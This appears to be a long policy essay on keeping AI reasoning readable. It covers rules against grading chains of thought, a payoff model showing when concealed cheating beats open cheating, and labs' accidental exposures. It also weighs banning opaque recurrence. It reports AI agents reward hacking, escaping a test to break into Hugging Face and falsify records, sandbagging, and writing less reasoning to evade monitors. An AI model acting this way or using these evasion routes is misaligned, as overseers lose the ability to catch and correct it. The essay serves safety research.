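OpenAI recommended that developers avoid strong pressure on the chain of thought. It accepted that light pressure can make a model more capable and better behaved, but warned that developers would struggle to tell when the model had begun to hide its intent. The case for banning even harmless or useful grading of reasoning is that nobody can see where the harm starts. The ban also makes raw reasoning awkward to show to customers, because developers haven't trained it to be polite. OpenAI suggested using a separate model to summarise or clean up the reasoning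 before a customer sees it.

In July 2025 Tomek Korbak and about forty other researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, published a joint position paper called *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Monitorability is the degree to which an observer can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues expected some monitorability because models need to write down intermediate steps to solve hard tasks and tend to write them down on easier ones too, but they called it fragile. They made a much milder request than a ban, asking developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train and release models.

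The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, stated the most general form of the rule, which is that developers should train a model only on its output, never on the method that produced it or on what researchers learn by examining that method. This version also protects tools that examine a model's internal activity, and it is much harder to obey. If engineers read a model's reasoning, find a flawed test and repair it, they have used the reasoning to shape the model. Baker and colleagues conceded that such repairs might exert "a very slight evolutionary pressure" on the chain of thought, though they had found no evidence of it.

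Taken literally, Mowshowitz's version would stop a developer from acting on anything an auditor found. A workable rule has to permit some indirect influence, and the laboratories' rule restricts only what the grader can read. That limit is somewhat arbitrary, but an inspector can check whether a developer has followed it.

### When concealment pays

The researcher Charles Ofria once tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each new organism separately and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop copying themselves until it was over. In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) argues that training against a monitor is the same kind of selection, and works out when it should favour concealment.

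In Hochberg's mathematical model, an AI agent faces a series of tasks, some of which have no honest solution. It can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a concealed way, or report that the task is impossible. A completed task earns a reward of 1, and at first so does cheating. The developer then adds a penalty, so that cheating earns nothing if the monitor catches it. Let x be the share of open cheating that the monitor catches and y the share of concealed cheating. Let k be what it costs the agent to cheat and c the further cost of concealing it. The average payoffs are

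open cheating: 1 − x − k

concealed cheating: 1 − y − c − k

Concealed cheating therefore pays better whenever

x − y > c

The agent does better to conceal its cheating if concealment reduces the probability of detection by more than it directly reduces the agent's payoff. Hochberg's example assumes that 30% of tasks are impossible and that the monitor catches 90% of open cheating but only 10% of concealed cheating. Cheating directly reduces the payoff by 0.01, concealing it by another 0.02, and honest work on a solvable task by 0.05. Concealment therefore reduces the probability of detection by 0.8, forty times the 0.02 it takes from the payoff.

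The table shows the agent's payoffs before the penalty, after it, and under two alternatives. In the last column, the developer also gives the agent 1 for reporting that a task is impossible, but checks a fifth of these reports and gives nothing for those it finds false.

| What the agent does | No penalty | Penalty for detected cheating | No reward for any cheating | Penalty plus pay for reports |
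| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Works honestly, solvable task | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Works honestly, impossible task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheats openly | 0.99 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| Cheats in a concealed way | 0.97 | 0.87 | −0.03 | 0.87 |
| Reports a solvable task as impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Reports an impossible task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With no penalty, open cheating is the best choice on every task. The penalty works on solvable tasks, where it makes honest work the best choice. But on impossible tasks, honest work earns nothing and concealed cheating earns 0.87. In Hochberg's simulation, the share of attempts flagged by the monitor drops from 29% to 3%, even though the agent ends up cheating on every impossible task, or 30% of the total. To remove that cheating, the monitor would have to catch more than 97% of concealed cases.

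The agent must also be able to tell which tasks are impossible. If it can't, honest work on a random task is worth 0.7 × 0.95 ≈ 0.67, and concealed cheating is better on every task. Even an agent that has some idea does better by concealed cheating on any task it thinks has more than about an 8% chance of being impossible.

A developer could impose a heavier penalty here, because a model in training cannot go bankrupt. But to deter cheating altogether, the penalty would have to exceed 8.7 times the reward for a completed task, or 17.4 times if the monitor also wrongly flagged 5% of honest attempts. The developer could not calculate the right penalty without knowing how much concealed cheating the monitor misses. A penalty too small to deter cheating altogether would also increase the advantage of concealed cheating over open cheating.

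The result depends heavily on concealment being easy, and the 0.02 is an illustrative value that nobody has measured. A value that low seems plausible for reasoning, where a model may only need to leave out a sentence. Concealing an action should usually be harder, because a deleted test file is gone regardless of what the model wrote about it. This difference helps to explain why the laboratories let graders penalise actions but not reasoning. Hochberg's condition still applies to both, and a penalty on actions could teach a model to take subtler ones.

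Experiments give the theory mixed support. Hochberg lists nine and considers them broadly consistent with it. In one, researchers penalised models for answers that a lie detector flagged. Models trained with a less accurate detector learned to evade it and deceived in over 85% of their responses, while those trained with a more accurate one became honest. In an Anthropic experiment, penalising blatant cheating in coding tasks prevented it. Training against a monitor can therefore work when the monitor catches nearly everything.

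Hochberg also reanalysed 266 published training runs in which models earned reward for passing a visible coding test and lost it when a probe of their internal activity detected signs of deception. The warning sign was a gap of over 30 percentage points between a model's pass rate on the visible test and its lower pass rate on a fuller set of tests. This gap appeared in 72% of comparable runs with no penalty, and in 53%, 34% and 14% as the penalty rose. Heavier penalties therefore went with less apparent cheating, the opposite of what a reader might expect from the theory. Still, a clean probe score was not a reliable sign of honesty. Of 67 runs that looked clean on two versions of the probe's score, 33 had a gap of more than 10 points.

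### Removing the reward or paying for honest reports

Hochberg's first alternative is to make cheating worthless, whether or not anyone detects it. A developer might lock the test files, or score programs on tests the model never sees. Hiding the cheating then has drawbacks and no benefit. OpenAI did this with the two tricks in Baker's experiment. Anthropic did something similar in 2026 when an early version of one model took reckless actions during internal use. According to Anthropic, the new training tasks rewarded the model only for avoiding such behaviour, not for finishing the job, because a reward for finishing might have encouraged more covert recklessness.

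Repair is limited because developers can fix only the flaws they know about. If they learn about flaws only through a monitor, the cheating that the monitor misses will survive. Repair therefore reduces the incentive to conceal cheating but does not remove it entirely, so developers also need to look for flaws in other ways.

The other alternative keeps the penalty but rewards the agent for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. In the example, a correct report earns 1, compared with 0.87 for concealed cheating. A reward below 0.87 would make concealed cheating the better choice. A high reward also tempts the agent to call hard tasks impossible, so the developer must check some of the reports, but checking too many can make concealed cheating the better choice again. If the developer checks 20% of reports, then on a task that the agent gives a 20% chance of being impossible, honest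 work is worth 0.76, a report 0.84 and concealed cheating 0.87. Checking 14% would make reporting the best choice, but the agent would then report many tasks that it could have solved.

Timing also matters. Hochberg simulated a single small neural network learning all the tasks together. When the penalty and the reward for reports began at the same time, concealed cheating still prevailed on impossible tasks in 50 of 100 runs. When the reward was in place before the penalty, 98 of 100 runs ended in honest reporting. These results come from a toy network, but they suggest that a developer should teach a model to admit failure before punishing it for cheating.

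Impossible tasks are a practical problem. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and Hochberg reports that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on a shared message board. OpenAI is now expanding its graders to reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

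The agents in that incident also tried to falsify the record of what they had done, and discussed doing so openly in their reasoning. The rule is meant to preserve this kind of evidence, but the evidence is useful only if somebody reads it in time. OpenAI recognised the intruders as its own agents only after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

OpenAI has since described a policy for the monitors that check for misalignment during training. Hochberg reports that when a monitor flags an attempt at misconduct, OpenAI leaves the reward in place and keeps the attempt in the training data, because penalising it might teach the model to hide its misconduct. Since the model goes on earning reward for known misconduct, the policy makes sense only if engineers use the flags to find and remove whatever caused the misconduct to be rewarded.

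### How Anthropic broke its own rule

Anthropic stated its version of the rule in an April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners. Anthropic wrote that it did not train against any monitoring of chains of thought or internal activity, with two exceptions. Filters with access to reasoning had screened some training transcripts from earlier models, and a technical error had given the reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. Those episodes all involved office work, using graphical computer interfaces, or a small set of science and engineering tasks. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

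Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, describes earlier mistakes of this kind in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought). One error exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in fewer than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because it had not clearly decided whether to avoid doing so.

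In August 2026 Anthropic published new estimates, which Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes and describes as lower bounds. The company said it had believed it had removed almost all sources of exposure, but then found more. According to Webull, a financial news page, new controls are meant to bring the share below 0.1%.

Redwood thinks that someone who inspected the grader's input for 100 random episodes would probably have caught the 8% error, if they knew the chain of thought should not be there. The last column of the table applies the same idea to the August estimates.

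| Model | Episodes with exposed reasoning | Chance that 100 random episodes include at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% | 99% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% |

For smaller leaks, Redwood suggests an automatic test that changes only the chain of thought and checks whether the reward changes. It guesses that building a fairly reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks. This is easy compared with finding a hidden disposition, but only the company can do it, because outsiders can't see the grader or its input. Everything the public knows about these breaches comes from the companies' own disclosures.

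Finding out how the exposure affected the models is much harder. In April Anthropic said that it did not know whether the error had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports results from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without arousing a monitor's suspicion. Mythos Preview succeeded about 4–5% of the time, compared with 0–3% for Opus 4.6 and less than 1% for Sonnet 4.6. It did better because it didn't mention the side task in its reasoning, whereas the older models, when they had plenty of room to reason, mentioned it on nearly every attempt.

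This is what one would expect if training had taught the model to be discreet in its reasoning, and according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic concluded in August that the exposure had substantially damaged monitorability. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the exposure, because Mythos Preview was also far more capable than the older models, which had some exposure too. To isolate it, Anthropic would have had to train the model again without the error.

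Anthropic also tested whether the wording of the model's reasoning contained a hidden code, and the result was more reassuring. The company trained two copies of the underlying model on reasoning from maths problems, one on the original text and the other on a paraphrase. Both did about equally well, so there was probably no hidden code. The test is little help in detecting omissions, because a plan missing from the original reasoning would also be missing from the paraphrase.

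Anthropic has also measured how hard it is to fool one of its training monitors. It asked Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts of cheating that the monitor had reliably caught. With one attempt per case, the model never got a transcript below the threshold for a severe issue. With up to fifty attempts and a view of the monitor's reasoning, it succeeded in about 40% of cases. Anthropic calls the fifty-attempt version unrealistically adversarial because it does not train against this monitor. Training would allow far more than fifty attempts, so the monitor's reliability depends on the company keeping its rule.

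### What OpenAI's evidence could rule out

Redwood had praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure. Later in 2026, OpenAI built a system to detect graders that could read reasoning, scanned its past training runs, and found that it had trained several released models with such graders. For one of these models, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI shared a draft of its findings with Redwood, which published *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* ("RL" is reinforcement learning).

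OpenAI argued that the exposure had probably done little harm. It found that graders that could see the reasoning agreed with graders that could not about as often as two blind graders with slightly different instructions agreed with each other. Seeing the reasoning therefore had no easily measurable effect on the rewards.

OpenAI also tracked a monitorability score through the affected part of training, using tests from its earlier paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, and the score stayed fairly constant. It repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again found the score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. Finally, it deliberately trained models with pressure on their reasoning, in most cases on more samples than the breach had affected, and the properties it measured did not change.

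Redwood mostly agreed. It estimated that this evidence removed 80% of the additional concern about deploying the models that news of the breach would otherwise have caused. Its reservations are about effects too small or too rare for the tests to detect. If two blind graders disagree 3% of the time, a comparison between graders could easily miss a 1% effect. A 1% effect could still matter because companies train models at such a large scale. In Redwood's hypothetical run of ten trillion tokens, if the affected grader scored 1.5% of the tokens and the reasoning swayed 1% of those scores, 1.5 billion tokens would have carried some pressure on the chain of thought.

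Redwood also describes a hypothetical case in which OpenAI would learn nothing from the monitorability score. In this case, the model's reasoning mentions a desire for power in one of every thousand affected attempts, or about 15 of every million attempts overall, and the grader marks down only those. The model might learn to stop mentioning the desire while reasoning just as openly about everything else. OpenAI's staff told Redwood that they thought this unlikely but could not share their reasons. Redwood estimated perhaps a 3% chance that the exposure had suppressed mentions of misaligned goals, or something similarly concerning.

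Even then, the chain of thought would probably reveal an attempt to do something damaging, because the model would have to plan it. More likely, researchers would miss an early warning that the model was misaligned, and the model might misbehave subtly or pass the problem on to later models that learned from its output.

How convincing the case is depends on how far one trusts OpenAI. Redwood says it looks very reasonable if the missing information would support the company, but is "absolutely not convincing" if the company chose its evidence to persuade. The most important missing fact is the amount of reinforcement learning involved, which is commercially sensitive. OpenAI's scan showed that the company had broken the rule and roughly how often. Studying the effect further could have taken months and would still have left some rare changes untested, which is a fair argument for having the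 rule.

### Pressure that the rule does not stop

A company that never lets a grader see a chain of thought can still train its models to reveal less in their reasoning. Developers grade a model's final answers and prefer ones that don't discuss cheating. A model that learns to leave cheating out of its answers may also leave it out of its reasoning, since it does not sharply distinguish the two. Researchers call this spillover. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that spillover explains much of why Anthropic's models seem to put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do, and that the accidental exposures are not the main cause.

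Later models can also inherit the problem, because the AI-written text they train on can include an older model's reasoning. If the older model learned to leave things out of its reasoning, a new model may copy the habit without ever being penalised by a grader. The effects of a breach can therefore outlast the original model, and a company would find them hard to undo without discarding useful data.

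For both reasons, Redwood thinks it would be a mistake for activists or company staff to focus too much on this one rule. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic made a related point when OpenAI first published its experiment. As Mowshowitz quotes him, people were treating the rule as a panacea, although a sufficiently smart deceptive model could choose not to reveal its deception. These objections show that the rule is insufficient, but they don't make direct grading any safer. They also mean that a company gains less from obeying the rule, and a regulator who made it compulsory might find that companies comply but their models are still hard to monitor.

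OpenAI has published some evidence that models are not yet good at deliberately hiding their thoughts. Starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking, its reports on new models include a score for "CoT controllability", which measures whether a model can deliberately steer its own chain of thought. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, reasoning models almost universally fail at this. The finding is relevant to Hubinger's deceptive model, which would need that kind of control. It is less relevant to grading, because Baker's model did not have to steer its reasoning deliberately; training rewarded whichever chains of thought happened to escape the monitor.

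Some researchers challenge the rule more directly. They think that supervising a chain of thought could make it more legible, for example by rewarding reasoning that is complete and in plain language. OpenAI hoped in 2025 that future research would find a way to train reasoning directly without teaching concealment, and the experiment with lie detectors suggests that an accurate enough grader might make this possible. But the grader would have to detect what a chain of thought had left out, and if it could do that reliably, the developer would need the chain of thought much less. A less reliable grader might reward reasoning that merely looks candid.

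That possibility is a good reason for the rule to exempt research on models that a company does not intend to release. In the meantime, companies can learn more from a model's reasoning without training on it. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI's researchers improved detection by asking models follow-up questions and showing the monitor the reasoning behind their replies. This works only with models that reason in text. A company could obey the rule and still build a model with opaque recurrence, which feeds internal numbers back into itself and can reason further without writing anything a monitor could read.

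## Whether to ban models that reason outside readable text

An ordinary language model writes its chain of thought one token at a time. It converts the text so far into lists of numbers and passes them through a fixed stack of layers, each of which recalculates the numbers from the previous layer's results. After the last layer, the model picks a single token and adds it to the text. It then starts again from the first layer with the longer text.

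The model stores intermediate numbers for every earlier position in the text, and each layer can use the ones that lower layers produced. It cannot use numbers from higher layers, so a result reached at the top can return to the bottom only as a written token. The 2025 position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* argues that long chains of reasoning in such a model must therefore pass through the text. Suppose a model has 100 layers and a problem takes 6,000 calculations, each dependent on the one before. If every layer does one of them, the model has to write about 60 tokens along the way.

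Opaque recurrence lets a model send numbers from later layers back to earlier ones without turning them into text. In the mild version, called recurrent depth or a looped transformer, the model runs some of its layers several times before it picks a token. If the 100-layer model ran all its layers twice before each token, it could solve the same problem in about 30 tokens. In the extreme version, which is what most people mean by neuralese, the model feeds the numbers from its last layer back into its first in place of a token, as many times as needed, so it could do all 6,000 calculations without writing any text.

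The numbers can also carry far more information than text does. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while a list of 10,000 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 160,000. These sizes are illustrative, and a model would not use all of that capacity. Someone who reads the text then sees fewer steps, with more happening between them. The developer still has the numbers, but nobody can read them the way people read English.

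### The reports about Astra

On 1 September 2026 the news site The Information reported, citing an anonymous source, that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released two days later, used recurrent depth. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

Greenblatt's full statement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra is hard to monitor*, was more measured than that sentence. Greenblatt thought the recurrence was probably limited and that Astra would still depend on written reasoning, though less than before. Greenblatt worried more that OpenAI would keep increasing the recurrence until a model reasoned almost entirely in numbers. Greenblatt had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in and said the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought. With enough private reasoning, the agents could have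 invented a consistent false record of their actions without leaving any sign in their text that they had done so.

Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, reports that several experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might copy the technique and take it further. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry.

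That red line is hard to find in writing. The position paper recommended that developers measure monitorability and take it into account. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which OpenAI belongs, stated only a preference for designs that need written reasoning. At most, OpenAI broke a strongly held expectation. It had helped create that expectation, since Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, co-wrote the position paper, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

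Pachocki replied within hours that the depth of calculation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. Depth means roughly how many successive calculations a model can do before it has to write something. By that measure, Astra is at most comparable to the 100-layer model that runs its stack twice, and far from neuralese. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, wrote that the day a leading laboratory trained a fully recurrent model would be "one of the darkest in the current AI era", and hoped laboratories would commit never to train one.

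Pachocki's clarification reassured some of the alarmed researchers. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it great news. But the clarification was a single number in a social media post. When Hashim (2026) asked for more detail, OpenAI pointed back to the post (*What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). The policy writer Dean Ball compared the dispute to arguing online about a public company's finances instead of having auditors examine them.

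### What OpenAI measured

Whatever the architecture contributed, Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes these results:

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How often the model obeyed an instruction about how to write its reasoning (750–1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Maths the model can do without written reasoning, in human working time | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
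| Share of deliberately missed questions that a monitor of the reasoning caught, when the model had orders to hide them | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |

The instructions in the first test included alternating capital and small letters. In one case, the testers told the model to think about anything except the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a desk and a mug by the window, then gave the right answer. Six months earlier, OpenAI had published a post titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*.

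Britain's AI Security Institute produced the maths figures. It warned that Astra might have been trained on similar problems, which would inflate the result. The last row comes from a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge on which OpenAI told both models to underperform.

Monitors that also see a model's actions do much better. When OpenAI told Astra to sabotage the company's software while finishing an ordinary coding task, a sensitive monitor that read everything caught nearly every attempt. In one exception, Astra sent requests to an unmonitored copy of a model and described the change as a permitted test. Underperforming on an exam, however, involves no suspicious action. The first layer of OpenAI's working monitoring system caught almost none of either model's underperformance on the test of dangerous knowledge, and the company concluded that it probably could not reliably catch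 covert underperformance.

Astra also wrote less reasoning when it was told that a monitor was present. OpenAI instructed it to attack a decoy server, and a monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack. When the testers added that such a monitor was present, without asking Astra to evade it, the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Astra's reasoning was much shorter, and in some attacks it wrote none.

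These results complicate a favourable finding in the same release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra may well behave better, but a model also receives fewer flags when its output reveals less of its misbehaviour.

OpenAI is somewhat reassured by a test in which Astra had to solve hard maths problems secretly while doing a coding job. Astra could solve them only by writing out its reasoning, which the monitor always detected. OpenAI infers that the danger is largely limited to misconduct that needs no written reasoning. Mowshowitz disagrees, arguing that a revolutionary whose notebook is read by the secret police can still use it for train times, as long as nobody writes down what the train is for. The test also made detection unusually easy,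 because the monitor was looking specifically for an irrelevant maths problem.

The next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, continued the trend. OpenAI's November report, summarised in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), found that it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests and showed more signs of recognising evaluations. In September OpenAI had promised not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it found new ways to demonstrate alignment. It did not name the limit, so outsiders cannot tell how close the new model came to it.

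### How much the architecture is to blame

OpenAI attributes Astra's decline to greater intelligence, and says that neither the architecture nor direct pressure on the chain of thought was a major cause. Mowshowitz doubts this because the decline was so steep. Based on Astra's general abilities, Mowshowitz would have expected it to manage five to nine minutes of maths without writing out its reasoning, not thirty.

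OpenAI's later research partly supports both sides. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models get better at reasoning without writing when their initial training makes them better at predicting text. Some architecture changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on AI-written data could increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers call these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. The pseudonymous writer draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, also finds that better text prediction is strongly linked to unwritten reasoning, and that looped designs can add to such reasoning.

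Outsiders cannot settle how much of the decline came from Astra's loops without a version of Astra that lacks them. It seems clear that a ban on opaque recurrence would remove only one cause. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by the British institute's researchers (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. A ban might slow that and give researchers more time to find a replacement for reading the text, but it wouldn't keep the text informative forever.

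### A test of results or a ban on the design

In August 2026, shortly before the Astra reports, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic proposed a rule that would apply to models regardless of architecture. Laboratories would agree to use a model internally only if it could not carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it, even after testers had done their best to bring out its abilities. The monitor could use any tool the laboratory uses in practice, including tools that examine the model's internal numbers. A test like SHADE-Arena would supply the sabotage tasks. Hubinger thought the laboratories might begin with a joint statement.

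Hubinger argued that opaque recurrence is dangerous almost entirely because it helps sabotage go unnoticed. Under this rule, people who expect better tools to make up for the lost text would have to show that the tools do so. A laboratory whose model failed could improve its monitors or undo whatever made the model harder to monitor.

This is an outcome audit, and Hubinger's critics in the discussion wanted a prophylactic rule against training such models. After the Astra reports, Korbak and Adler called publicly for joint commitments along similar lines. The critics argued mainly that the test comes too late. A laboratory can run it only on a finished model, when it has already spent a great deal of money and many employees badly want to release their work. For every new model, the safety staff would then have to win an argument about whether the testers pushed the model hard enough and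 whether the monitor is good enough. Retraining would be so expensive that the laboratory would probably settle for a small repair.

Astra's results suggest how such an argument might go. A sensitive monitor that reads everything catches nearly all of Astra's sabotage, so Astra passes by that standard. But the system OpenAI uses ranks alerts by urgency, and Astra sometimes avoided the top rank, which pages the security team. Whether Astra passes Hubinger's test therefore depends partly on whether a low-priority alert counts as catching the sabotage. OpenAI's staff could disagree about that in good faith, and those who wanted to use the model would have a reasonable case.

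A model could also pass by failing the sabotage tasks on purpose, and OpenAI has found that it would struggle to notice this. Hubinger suggested training a copy of the model to complete the tasks without alerting the monitor, which should make deliberate failure harder to sustain. But with enough of this training, almost any capable model might learn to beat the monitor, and Hubinger thought the test would eventually become too strict. Hubinger said the trickiest question in the proposal is probably how much training is fair.

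The critics also objected that tests cover only the behaviours testers have thought of. People who read chains of thought sometimes notice things they were not looking for. Such discoveries could become rarer without anyone recording the decline, even if a model's score on sabotage tasks stayed the same.

Another objection was that the harm might appear too slowly for anyone to connect it with the design. Suppose the longest problem a model can solve without writing out its reasoning starts at four minutes for both an ordinary and a recurrent design, then doubles with each generation of the ordinary design and triples with each generation of the recurrent one. After one generation the figures are 8 and 12 minutes, and a company could easily attribute the difference to better training data. After four generations they are 64 and 324 minutes, and by then the company has spent years adapting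 its software and research to the recurrent design.

Hubinger replied that getting a design removed on clear evidence is easier than getting it banned on suspicion. This resembles Justice Stevens's view that courts should condemn a practice only after they have experience with it. The critics agreed that evidence would help but doubted it would arrive in time to act on.

The Astra release favours the critics, though not decisively. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability as it began releasing the model. Its main reason for going ahead was that monitors reading both text and actions still worked. A strict version of Hubinger's rule might even have permitted the release. Still, the rule applies only to finished models, and in this case a bad result on a finished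 model did not stop its release.

Later research offers some hope that developers can restore a model's monitorability after it is lost. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes extra training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. The training needs no monitor, so it does not directly teach a model to evade one. It improved monitorability in three models that researchers had made harder to monitor by compressing the reasoning, training against a monitor and training on invented documents. It is unclear whether the method would also work on a model that had lost monitorability because of its architecture.

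The main critic suggested combining the two rules. With a ban on recurrent designs, somewhat less would depend on the tests, which would still catch losses unrelated to architecture. The critic also suggested that laboratories could promise to publish their results and let an outside party check them, rather than having to reach a passing score, since people are less tempted to manipulate a test that blocks nothing. That makes sense if a ban already blocks recurrent designs. Without a ban, laboratories could publish a terrible score and carry on.

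### Where to draw the line

A rule cannot ban all unwritten reasoning, because every language model does some between one token and the next. It also cannot ban the reuse of internal numbers, because ordinary models already reuse the ones they stored for earlier text. Drafters have to define opaque recurrence narrowly enough to exclude what ordinary models do.

A ban on looping, in which a model runs the same layers more than once for each token, would be clear but would forbid the wrong models. A model that runs 20 layers five times does 100 successive calculations per token, the same number as an ordinary 100-layer model. The ban would forbid the looped model but permit an ordinary 1,000-layer model, which could do ten times as many successive calculations before writing anything.

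Depth is a better measure. In *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research recommends "opaque serial depth", a measure from Google DeepMind. It is roughly the longest chain of dependent calculations that a model can complete without producing readable text. An ordinary model's design limits this depth, whereas full neuralese has no fixed limit. A regulator could set a cap at, say, twice the depth of GPT-4, and would then judge both the 20-layer loop and the 1,000-layer stack by how long a chain each can complete without readable text.

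A cap on depth would still miss much unreadable reasoning. Redwood warns that AI agents could communicate unreadably by passing stored internal numbers to one another, which would add little depth. A cap at twice GPT-4's depth would also have allowed Astra, even though its unwritten maths improved more than eightfold over Sol's, if the British figures are right. Depth limits how many steps a model can take without writing them out, but not how much each step achieves. Companies would presumably also stay just under the cap, as Emerson Electric did with the threshold in section 16(b).

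Compliance with a ban, though, should be easier to check than compliance with the rule against grading reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI broke that rule by accident, but a company is unlikely to add recurrence to its largest model accidentally, and many of its engineers would have to know about it. Redwood thinks outside evaluators could verify a company's depth figures without seeing the design, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false claims. The Astra case supports this, since a single anonymous source made the design public before the model came out. In the cost comparison, s, the share of the conduct that continues in secret, would probably be small among the few companies that can train such models.

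### Reports, preferences and responsibility

Redwood wants companies to report the depth of every model, including research prototypes, that is at least as good as the best public models of six months earlier. It also wants them to share evidence of how monitorability varies with architecture, but it has not proposed a cap on depth. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish what they found, perhaps every six months. Each company would also publish a policy explaining what evidence it would need before accepting a deeper design, and how it would trade performance against monitorability.

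Including prototypes partly addresses the critics' point about timing, because a company can abandon a design more cheaply early in its research. It also partly addresses the position of Hubinger, who wanted evidence before a ban. But reporting doesn't oblige anyone to stop, and a company that reported a steep rise in depth might show its competitors that the technique works.

The Frontier Model Forum's preference is weaker still. In its January 2026 brief, the Forum asks developers, "all else equal", to prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, but adds that other considerations may override this. All else is rarely equal when another design would make a model better or cheaper, so the preference stops applying when a company is tempted to use that design. The preference also lasts only until researchers can learn as much from a model's internal numbers as they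 now learn from its text. A ban with the same condition would give companies a reason to fund the research that would end it.

Lawyers have another reason to want readable reasoning. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability and that companies should not sacrifice accountability for capability. They begin with the year's incidents, in which AI agents broke into several companies' systems and one sent a false tip to a real police department. Without readable reasoning, it is harder to establish whether an agent blundered or planned such an incident, and whether the developer should have foreseen it, even when the harm is known.

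Reasoning outside readable text extends the case for a rule beyond hidden dispositions, but it doesn't necessarily justify a ban. A court could instead presume that a developer was at fault if its design left no readable record, much as the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* presumes carelessness. That would give companies a strong reason to keep records, unless they lacked the money to pay damages.

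### What companies would lose

According to Kahn, recurrent depth can make models considerably more efficient, at a time when many businesses complain about the price of the best ones. Hashim says it gets more performance from a smaller, cheaper model. But recurrent depth does not automatically reduce calculation. In the example at the start of this section, the looped model writes half as many tokens but runs twice as many layers for each, so it does the same amount of calculation. The gain has to come from needing a smaller model or from the extra information that the numbers carry.

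Full neuralese is slower to train, which may protect written reasoning for a while. When developers train an ordinary model on existing text, they can process every position at once because they already know all the words. If each position depends on numbers the model computed at the previous one, they have to process the positions in order, which takes much longer. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* lists this as one reason companies may not switch, along with the business value of being able to read a model's reasoning. For example, customers will want to know why an agent deleted the wrong files.

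Companies therefore have their own reasons to keep reasoning readable, but those reasons are probably too weak. As Mowshowitz argues, monitorability benefits the public as well as the developer, so a developer left to itself will sacrifice too much of it. Competition makes this worse, because a laboratory may fall behind if it is the only one to give up recurrence, though none would lose ground to the others if they all did. Much of recurrence's value to one company is the lead it gives over rivals, which should not count towards b, the benefit of recurrence to everybody.

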